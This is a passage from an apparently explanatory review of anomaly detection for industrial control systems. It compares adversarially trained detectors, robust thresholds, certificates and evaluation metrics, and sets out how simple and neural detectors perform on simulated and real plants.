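*Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a search program to generate the attacks. Its system, Evo-Defender, uses a neural network to predict how the plant will respond to manipulated readings, commands or controller settings. The program tries many random manipulations, or derives new ones from the most promising, and scores each on how close the network predicts it will bring the plant to a safety limit and how much it differs from earlier attacks. The score does not reward evading the detector.

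The defender is a small neural network that starts with random weights. Whenever it misclassifies a run, it retrains on the misclassified data and a stored selection of older examples, so that it still detects earlier attacks. The training also penalises the network for performing unequally on normal data and attacks, and resets neurons that have stopped contributing. With these measures, the defender for a simulated chemical plant reached the target performance after 68 recorded runs instead of 224.

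Hu and colleagues tested it on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on a real robotic arm that stacks plastic blocks. The test attacks were new, but the same program had generated them. The comparison detectors were three networks that raise an alarm when their predictions are wrong:

| Plant | Detector | New attacks detected | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical simulation | Evo-Defender | 89 of 103 | 7 |
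| Chemical simulation | Three prediction networks | 103 of 103 each | 36 to 38 |
| Robotic arm | Evo-Defender | 38 of 44 | 0 |
| Robotic arm | Three prediction networks | 5 to 14 of 44 | 0 |

Evo-Defender has a clear advantage on the robotic arm. In the chemical simulation, it missed 14 attacks that the other detectors caught, but it gave only seven false alarms, far fewer than they did. The comparison would have been fairer if the other detectors' thresholds had been raised until they also gave seven.

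It also flagged only 36% of individual attacked samples in the chemical simulation. Its accuracy was 92%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 89%, because about 89% of the samples were normal.

In the chemical simulation, the defender's detection rate was 97% for attacks used in training and 86% for new attacks from the same source, so it had not merely memorised the training attacks. But no attacker trained against the finished detector, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their generated attacks do not cover everything an intelligent attacker might do.

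### Co-evolution in a digital twin

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) has an attacker and a detector adapt to each other inside a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with a real plant. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to find which valve and pump settings to change. After each step it receives the detector's anomaly score, and its reward is the disruption it causes minus a penalty based on that score. It therefore has a direct incentive to evade the current detector, unlike the search program in Evo-Defender.

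The defender combines an LSTM, an autoencoder and an isolation forest. Half of each training batch is normal data, and the other half contains newly discovered attacks, altered copies of them and older attacks. The older attacks should help prevent cycles like the one in the tank example.

This process found an attack on the simulated chemical reactor that the original detector often missed. The attacker slowly increased the coolant flow over 90 minutes, which looked like ordinary drift, and then abruptly changed two other settings. Neither stage looked dangerous alone, but together they made the reactor fail. Engineers could use this finding to improve the plant's safety limits, whether or not the detector improved.

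On attacks discovered this way, co-evolution raised the F1 score from 0.65 to 0.89 and cut the detection delay from more than 20 minutes to three and a half. The lower score came from the same three detectors without this training, so the improvement came from the training rather than from combining detectors. But the defender had trained on the attacks in the test. Malikussaid and Sutiyo concede that better performance on them was to be expected, and argue that the main achievement is a process that keeps finding and fixing weaknesses. That is a reasonable aim, but the scores don't measure it. A direct test would be to freeze the defender after, say, ten rounds, train a new attacker against it, and check whether that attacker did less damage than one trained against the defender from round one.

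### Designing for the hardest change to detect

Instead of searching for attacks, a designer can specify a set of attacks or noise distributions that might occur and prove a guarantee that holds for all of them. The guarantee's value depends on how well that set covers what actually occurs.

Xie, Liang and Veeravalli (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, assume that the distribution of normal data, Q, is known and that a few labelled examples show what the data look like after a change. They consider every distribution P close to those examples and find the one most similar to normal operation. This is the least-favourable distribution, and it minimises

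KL(P‖Q) = average of log(p(x)/q(x)) when x follows P

A CUSUM detector then adds up the log-likelihood ratio between the least-favourable distribution and Q.

Suppose a residual normally has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an attack raises the mean by between 1 and 3. The least-favourable change is 1, and the detector adds the residual minus 0.5 to a running total at each step. With a sample every 30 seconds, an alarm threshold of 8 keeps false alarms to at most about one a day. An attack that shifts the mean by 1 adds 0.5 per step on average and causes an alarm after about 16 steps, or eight minutes. A shift of 3 causes an alarm after about three steps.

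A detector designed for a shift of 3 would catch that shift in about two steps, but its total would fall on average during a shift of 1, so it might never raise an alarm. Designing for the hardest case, here the smaller shift, avoids this failure but delays detection of large attacks by about one step.

The protection covers only shifts in the set. During a shift of 0.4, even the robust detector's total falls by 0.1 per step on average. The designer could include smaller shifts, but the detector would then take longer to raise an alarm. If the set included normal operation, the log-likelihood ratio would be zero and the detector would never raise an alarm.

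Xie and colleagues prove that their detector has the shortest worst-case delay in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare, which is weaker than a guarantee for a particular false-alarm rate. They also assume that observations are independent and keep the same distribution throughout the attack. An attacker who pauses whenever the CUSUM total rises, as Kurt and colleagues described, violates this assumption. Xie and colleagues' test on real data used recordings of human activity, not data from a plant.

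The distribution of normal data may also be uncertain. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Xie, 2022) defines one set of distributions for normal data and another for changed data, and builds the detector from a least-favourable pair, one from each set. The normal set can include a small baseline shift, but the two sets must not overlap, so the detector cannot cover an attack that looks like permitted drift.

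### The price of not knowing the noise

The usual chi-squared threshold assumes Gaussian noise. If the real noise produces extreme values more often, the detector will exceed its false-alarm budget. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, assume only that the residual has a mean of zero and a known covariance. Their threshold is

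α = p / A

where p is the number of sensor outputs and A is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With one output and a rate of 1%, the threshold is 100, compared with 6.63 for Gaussian noise.

The threshold has to be this high because the declared set includes some very strange noise. For instance, the residual could be zero 99% of the time and ten standard deviations from zero the other 1%. Its variance would still be 1, and any threshold below 100 would give false alarms on 1% of samples.

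An attacker can exploit all of this extra room. In the one-sensor plant from the section on alarm thresholds, the largest steady hidden error is five times the square root of the threshold:

| What the designer assumes about normal residuals | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Largest hidden steady error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with known variance | 6.63 | 12.9 |
| Known variance, and the chi-squared score varies as much as with Gaussian noise | 15.1 | 19.4 |
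| Known variance only | 100 | 50 |

The middle row illustrates the approach of *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020), which uses more of the noise's statistical properties to rule out strange distributions. Each additional assumption shrinks the set of possible distributions and lowers the threshold, but engineers have to estimate those properties from limited data, and extreme values are the hardest to estimate.

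The fully robust detector's hidden error grows quickly as the false-alarm budget gets stricter. With one sample every 30 seconds and one false alarm a day, its threshold is 2,880 and its hidden error is 268, compared with a hidden error of 17.9 for the Gaussian detector. Renganathan and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that their guarantee covers false alarms but the damage an attacker can do increases.

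### Thresholds based on Wasserstein distance

A less extreme option is to allow only distributions close to recorded data. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a heap of sand. In its simplest form, the distance is 0.1 both when every residual rises by 0.1 and when one residual in a hundred rises by 10.

Li and Martínez (2020), in *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations*, store a large benchmark of residuals from normal operation and measure its distance from the latest residuals. The alarm threshold is

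α = ε_B + ε_D

Here ε_B is how far the benchmark may be from the true noise distribution, and ε_D is how far a short window of normal data may stray from that distribution by chance. If both limits hold, the triangle inequality means the benchmark and the window can be at most ε_B + ε_D apart. In a simulation with 1,000 benchmark residuals, windows of 100 and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was 3.68%.

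This detector compares whole distributions, so it can catch some attacks that leave the chi-squared score unchanged, such as the one that makes every random residual negative. The Wasserstein distance between those false residuals and normal ones is about 0.8. With ε_B = 0.1 and ε_D = 0.3, the threshold is 0.4, so the detector should raise an alarm.

The attacker can still stay inside the benchmark radius by drawing residuals at random from normal data and lowering each by 0.1. Li and Martínez prove that, with their simulation's settings, this attack goes unflagged at least 96% of the time. In the one-sensor plant, it would hide an average error of 0.5.

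The guarantee also assumes a known linear plant whose noise does not change and rarely takes extreme values. If wear shifts all normal residuals by 0.5, the distance from the old benchmark becomes about 0.5, so the detector raises false alarms most of the time and the 5% limit no longer applies. The designer could allow for wear by raising ε_B to 0.5, which would raise the threshold to 0.8. An attacker could then imitate the wear and hide an average error of 2.5, and the attack with only negative residuals would be right at the threshold.

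### Certificates for altered data

A certificate for altered inputs is a proof that no small change to the readings can suppress a particular alarm. It depends on how quickly the detector's score can change. If the score changes by at most K for each unit of change in the readings, then

certified change = (score − threshold) / K

In the burst-pipe example, normal pressure is always twice the flow, but the sensors report a flow of 3 and a pressure of 2. Suppose the score is the straight-line distance to the nearest normal pair, which is 1.79 here, and the threshold is 1. Moving a point by one unit changes this distance by at most one unit, so K is 1. Any attacker must therefore alter the readings by at least 0.79 to hide the burst.

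For a neural network, the provable value of K may be much larger. If it were 20, the same margin would certify changes only up to 0.04. The certificate also assumes that the attacker makes small changes. This makes sense for an attacker who must alter a photograph without a person noticing, but someone who controls a flow sensor can usually report any value. Changing the reported flow from 3 to 1 hides the burst completely, and the certificate does not rule this out. A more useful declared set for a plant would limit how many sensors the attacker controls and let those sensors report anything within their range.

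A certificate for training data guarantees a detector's result as long as an attacker corrupts no more than a set amount of the recording. For example, engineers could train eleven separate detectors, each on a different week, and raise an alarm when at least six flag an attack. False data in one week can change only one detector's vote. If nine detectors flag an attack, corrupting any three weeks would still leave at least six votes, enough to raise the alarm.

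Each detector then has only one week of data, which may not include a filter wash or a second product, and the oldest detector may be out of date. The proof also fails if the attacker adds a little false data every week, as in gradual poisoning, because all eleven detectors may then be corrupted. To keep the certificate valid, engineers would need at least some weeks that they knew were clean, for example because they had checked the readings against independent measurements at the time.

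## What detectors achieve at an alarm rate operators can handle

Few detectors have guarantees like those in the previous section, so engineers usually have to choose by published test scores. The most useful score for a control room is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. Most studies report other scores, and Lamberts and colleagues list ambiguous metrics among the widespread problems in research on industrial detectors.

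### Scores that mislead

The AUC covers every possible threshold, including those that would flood operators with alarms. Suppose detector A scores half of the attacked samples higher than every normal sample and cannot tell the other half from normal data. Its AUC is 0.75. Detector B scores every attacked sample higher than 95% of normal samples but lower than the remaining 5%, so its AUC is 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, A detects half of the attacked samples and B detects none. B becomes useful only if operators accept a false-positive rate of 5%, or 144 false alarms a day at one sample every 30 seconds.

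A milder version of this happened with Kitsune, a network intrusion detector built from many autoencoders. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compares it with a boxplot rule, a textbook way to find outliers. The two had similar AUCs, but the boxplot did better at low false-positive rates.

F1 depends on a single threshold, which researchers often choose after seeing the labels. Suppose that a detector's scores stayed below 2 during training, but that during the test drift raises normal scores to about 3 and attacks score about 5. A threshold of 2 would flag every sample, and if 12% of the samples belong to attacks, F1 would be 0.21. A researcher who knows the labels can pick a threshold of 4 and report an F1 of 1.00, but plant operators have no labels to use in choosing it. *PhaseNet++* (2026) sets its threshold before the test, at the 99th percentile of validation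 scores, so the choice does not depend on the test labels.

The third problem is point adjustment, which counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags any of them, before F1 is calculated. For example, if attacks last 1,000 samples each and make up 12% of the data, a program that flags 1% of all samples at random will almost certainly hit every attack at least once, so its adjusted detection rate is 100%. About 93% of the samples counted as detections are then correct, and F1 rises from 0.02 to 0.96.

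Real data give much the same result. *Position* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested random guesses on SWaT. With point adjustment, the guesses had an F1 of 0.963, better than all seven published methods in the comparison. Without it, their F1 was 0.218, the same as a detector would get by flagging everything. The adjustment also inflates the scores of real detectors. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the F1 of one set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

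Point adjustment has a sensible rationale. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that an operator who gets one alarm during an attack can examine the whole period and find the rest. But the adjusted score hardly penalises false alarms and ignores delay. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives an example in which flagging the first three samples of an anomaly earns the same adjusted detection rate as flagging three later ones. If an attack makes a tank overflow after ten minutes, the later alarm could come too late to prevent it.

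*Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends the composite F-score when one warning per attack is enough. This score counts detected attacks but measures precision sample by sample, so the random program above would score only 0.21. Another variant counts an attack as detected only if the alarm comes within a set number of samples of the attack's start.

Several newer metrics have replaced point adjustment. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them on 250 single-sensor recordings by measuring how often a random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score. A single random run reached that level on at most 11% of recordings under any of the new metrics. The best of 41 random runs reached it on 98% of recordings under affiliation-F1, 60% to 64% under AUC and related metrics, and no more than 14% under most precision-based metrics. When a recording contains only one short anomaly,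 a random detector's AUC varies widely around 0.5, so a researcher who tries enough random seeds will eventually get a high score. Lyu therefore recommends reporting a single run or disclosing the number of attempts.

### Eleven detectors, two processes, three false alarms a day

In Argonne National Laboratory's work on a sodium loop, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked four detectors by AUC in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*. Change-point detection came first with 0.785 and an autoencoder last with 0.580, but AUC does not measure how many attacks either would catch at a tolerable alarm rate. In the October 2026 study, Blakely instead fixed a false-positive budget of 0.1% before seeing any results. For a detector that scores every sample, this allows about three false alarms a day.

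The study compares a sodium test loop with 143 channels (sensor readings and commands) and the simulated Tennessee Eastman process with 53. Its 11 detectors belong to four families:

| Family | Detectors | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | PCA reconstruction, Hotelling's T², isolation forest, change-point detection | Unusual levels or combinations of levels; for change-point detection, unusually fast changes |
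| Neural | Autoencoder, LSTM | A large reconstruction or prediction error |
| Dependency | Bayesian network, correlation-based detector | Broken statistical relations between channels |
| Causal | DYNOTEARS, NTS-NOTEARS, PCMCI+ | A change in the estimated map of which channels influence which |

Blakely derived nine disturbances from a safety analysis of the facility. The analysis had identified ways a compromised sensor or controller could make a control action unsafe. A program applied the disturbances to recordings of normal operation. Two of them could not run on the simulator because it lacked the necessary equipment.

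Each disturbance has four severity tiers, which set its size relative to the channel's permitted range. If the range starts at ℓ and has width S, the program draws a level

x = ℓ + S × b

where b is a random number between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution. At tier 1, b varies only as much as the channel normally does. At tier 2 its standard deviation is a sixth of the range, and at tier 3 most draws fall near the two limits. Tier 4 widens the range itself. For a tank with a permitted range of 0.4 to 0.8 m and a normal standard deviation of 2 cm, the false level would vary by about 2 cm at tier 1 and 7 cm at tier 2.

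The main results are for tier 2, where the disturbances are often far from normal operation but never leave the permitted range, so they don't trigger a simple limit alarm. On the plant, such an alarm detected none of the "physics violation" samples at tier 2, 67% at tier 3 and 83% at tier 4.

The table gives the share of disturbed samples flagged by the best detector in each family at tier 2, first on the plant and then on the simulator:

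| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature readings shifted together | 1.00 / – | 0.12 / – | 0.02 / – | 1.00 / – |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 1.00 |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 1.00 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
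| Related channels shifted consistently | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.83 |
| Sensors pinned to a fixed value ("physics violation") | 1.00 / – | 0.10 / – | 0.02 / – | 0.00 / – |
| Sensor precision gradually degraded | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 1.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 1.00 |

The classical family reached a detection rate of 1.00 on six of the seven simulated disturbances and seven of the nine plant disturbances. The neural family did well on some simulated disturbances but exceeded 0.10 on only four of the nine plant disturbances, and never by much. Its detection rate for sensor drift fell from 1.00 on the simulator to 0.10 on the plant. The table omits the ninth disturbance, a replay of earlier readings, because every family scored 0.00 on it in both processes.

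### How far to trust these rates

Comparing the best detector from each family favours the classical family, because it has four detectors and the neural family has only two. The best detector in a family can also differ from one disturbance to the next. A plant that ran all four classical detectors, each at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, could get up to about 12 false alarms a day, instead of the three it would get from one detector.

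The rates are measured per sample, not per attack, so a low rate may understate how many attacks a detector detected. *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, slides, April 2026) describes disturbances that last an hour, or 120 samples. At a rate of 0.12, a detector could have flagged about 14 samples in every disturbance, giving operators an alarm each time, or it could have flagged every sample in about one disturbance in eight and missed the rest.

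The test period fell within the training period, and Blakely set the thresholds on data already used to train the detectors, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on later data. In the SWaT experiment by Koistinen and colleagues, a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on 2015 data produced a rate of about 1% on 2017 data.

The fall from simulator to plant also has more than one possible cause. The simulated process is a chemical works and the real one is a sodium loop, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of simulation from that of the type of process. Blakely reduced this problem by disturbing only temperatures, pressures, flows, levels, damper positions and the commands that affect them. The program altered recordings, so no controller could respond to the false values. The lack of a response might make an attack easier or harder to detect.

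Most importantly for security, nobody optimised the disturbances against the detectors. A rate of 1.00 on a fixed disturbance is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who keeps adjusting the readings to stay below the threshold, as attackers did in the earlier experiments on stealthy and concealed attacks.

### A frozen sensor looks calm

Change-point detection reached an AUC of 1.000 on four disturbances but could not detect two others that look obvious on a graph. Its score combines the difference between consecutive readings, the change in that difference, and the recent variance:

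score = 0.5 × first difference + 0.3 × second difference + 0.2 × rolling variance

If an attacker adds 3 to every value from a sensor, readings of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0 become 5.0, 5.1 and 5.0, but the differences between consecutive readings and the variance stay the same. Only the jump at the start of the attack could raise the detector's score. When Blakely shifted related channels this way, the detector's AUC on the plant was 0.500, no better than guessing.

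A frozen sensor is even harder for the detector to catch. Healthy sensor readings always contain some noise, but frozen readings have no differences or variance, so the detector scores them as less anomalous than normal ones. Its AUC for frozen sensors on the plant was 0.440 to 0.447. PCA reconstruction, which uses the level of the readings, reached 1.000 on the same disturbance.

The autoencoder also had a high AUC on pinned sensors (0.965). But at tier 2 and a budget of 0.1%, the better of the two neural detectors flagged only 10% of the disturbed samples. In plant data too, a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most disturbed samples at a low alarm rate.

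A plant could cover both kinds of disturbance by running a detector that measures levels alongside one that measures changes, and raising an alarm when either does. Limiting each detector to an alarm rate of 0.05% would keep the combined rate at or below 0.1%. Two detectors that both measure levels would add much less coverage for the same combined limit.

Wolsing, Kus and colleagues (2023), in *One IDS is not Enough!*, measured the potential gain on SWaT with eight detectors. The best one found 30 of the 36 attacks, and together they found 33. But the best one also raised 217 false alarms in the four-day test, or about 54 a day. A budget of three a day allows 12 over the whole test, and only three of the eight stayed within it:

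| Detector | What it checks | Attacks found | False alarms in four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax | Readings outside their normal range | 23 of 36 | 9 |
| Steadytime | Values that stay constant for an abnormal time | 14 of 36 | 4 |
| Histogram | An unusual distribution of recent values | 13 of 36 | 0 |

All three are very simple. Together, they would raise at most 13 false alarms, or about three a day. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other five, because nobody had adjusted their thresholds to meet this budget.

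Wolsing and colleagues also found that combinations did much better when they allowed for one detector reacting to an attack later than another.

### Why no detector caught the replay

The zeros for replay seem at first to conflict with earlier results from Erba, Taormina and colleagues, who found that replaying only some of the sensors usually made an attack in the BATADAL data easier to detect.

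The two experiments replayed old readings under different conditions. In BATADAL, the replay hid an attack on a water network where demand changed during the day. The sensors that the attacker did not control still showed the effects of the attack and the current demand, which conflicted with the old readings. Blakely inserted old readings into a record of normal operation, almost all of it at steady state. No physical attack affected the other sensors, and the old readings were probably very close to the ones they replaced.

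In the burst-pipe example, the mismatched readings gave an autoencoder score of 1.6. In a steady plant, the flow might vary only between 1.98 and 2.02, with the pressure at twice the flow. The worst mismatch a replay could then cause is a flow of 2.02 with a pressure of 3.96, or a flow of 1.98 with a pressure of 4.04. Either would score about 0.0006, which ordinary sensor noise could easily hide.

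The zeros therefore mean that the detectors could not detect the substitution itself. They might still have detected a physical attack if the replay had covered only some of the affected sensors. The two studies have consistent results on full replay. In BATADAL, it reduced the autoencoder's detection rate to 0% even during a physical attack.

Replay attacks are easiest when a plant is steady, because almost any old recording will match the current readings. The watermarks and setpoint changes described earlier work by making old recordings stop matching.

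### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between simulated and real data for ordinary faults. The researchers tested 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on a small distillation plant in Germany. The plant ran one process with water, one with a mixture of butanol and water, and one that purified chemicals called OMEs. The researchers deliberately caused some of the faults, which included clogging, overheating and operator errors.

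The average F1 score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plant, and no method exceeded 0.718 on any of the plant's processes. A detector that flagged everything would do surprisingly well by comparison, because faults make up a large share of the test data:

| Process | Share of test samples with a fault | F1 for flagging everything | Average F1 of the 30 methods | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
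| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| OME | 36% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The comparison is rough because the third column uses the ordinary F1, while Hartung and colleagues used a version that compares overlapping time intervals. Still, it suggests that many of the methods were barely useful on two of the three processes.

Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. Faults in the plant developed gradually, while the simulator's begin with a sudden step. The plant's sensors were 5 to 20 times noisier, and its controllers hid faults by compensating for them. If a water tank leaks, for example, the controller runs the pump longer and the level stays normal, so a detector has to monitor the pump commands as well.

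These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. The simulator may also be too easy. Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on it.

Each process had its own faults, so the gap could come from the faults or from the data. Blakely built the disturbances for both processes in the same way and still found large drops. Together, the studies are strong evidence that a detection rate measured on a simulator does not carry over to a plant. More plant data are becoming available for such tests, including labelled recordings from a running BASF process in the *NoBOOM* collection.

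The ranking of detectors may carry over between processes better than their rates do. At the 0.1% budget, Blakely found that about 78% of detector pairs, excluding ties, ranked in the same order on both processes. The evidence for this is weak. Randomly relabelling the detectors would produce as much agreement as observed about one time in 41 over all tiers, but about one time in six at tier 2 alone. Engineers could use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but they would have to measure detection and false-alarm rates on their own plant.

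### Simple and complex detectors

Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning beats classical methods on real data, which seems to contradict the Argonne results. The best deep method for each of the three processes had an average F1 of 0.624, compared with 0.562 for the best classical method. But there were 26 deep methods to choose from and only four classical ones. Their supplementary tables also list a higher classical score on the water data than the main paper does, which raises the 0.562 to 0.572. The average classical method did slightly better than the average deep one, at 0.55 against 0.53.

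Each study thus favours the detector family with more entrants. The sodium-loop study is better evidence about alarms because it reports results at a fixed false-alarm rate, but it covers only two neural detectors, neither tuned for the plant. Neural networks therefore seem to have no dependable advantage in steady operation.

Tests on public datasets support the same conclusion. Sarfraz and colleagues found that PCA reconstruction error scored an F1 of 0.833 on SWaT, while the best of the seven published methods scored 0.810. On WADI with all 127 sensors, the scores were 0.501 and 0.347. They picked every threshold on the test data, as the earlier papers had done, so all these scores are too optimistic. They also trained linear models to copy the outputs of several neural networks. On SWaT, the copy of a graph network scored 0.808 and the original 0.810, so the network's extra complexity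 contributed almost nothing to detection.

Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, tested four rules that treat each signal separately. Three are in the table above, and the fourth looks for unusually steep changes. On four industrial datasets, such rules found more attacks than the complex detectors did on average. Operators can also see from an alarm which sensor to check and why.

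Small design choices still matter. The plain range check that Sarfraz and colleagues tested on SWaT had an F1 of only 0.231, hardly better than flagging everything, probably because some normal readings drifted outside their old range. In MinMax, Wolsing and colleagues widen the range by half its width on each side. For a tank that normally stays between 0.4 and 0.8 m, MinMax would accept anything from 0.2 to 1.0 m. The wider range prevents many false alarms but also lets an attacker forge a level of 0.9 m undetected.

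The success of simple rules therefore depends as much on the benchmarks as on the rules. Wolsing and colleagues point out that many SWaT attacks push a reading out of range, freeze it or change it abruptly. An attacker who knew the four rules could avoid all of these.

*Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (Sobonski and Roedig, 2024) also found that simple methods did very well on a simulated autoclave, but that changing environmental conditions caused significant difficulty. Neural networks may be worth their complexity in plants that often start up, shut down or switch products. Blakely expects them to outperform the classical detectors there, but could not test this because the sodium loop's record contained no start-ups or shutdowns. Engineers at such a plant could compare a neural detector with PCA and a few simple rules on their own recordings, at the same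 false-alarm rate, and adopt it only if it catches disturbances that the others miss.
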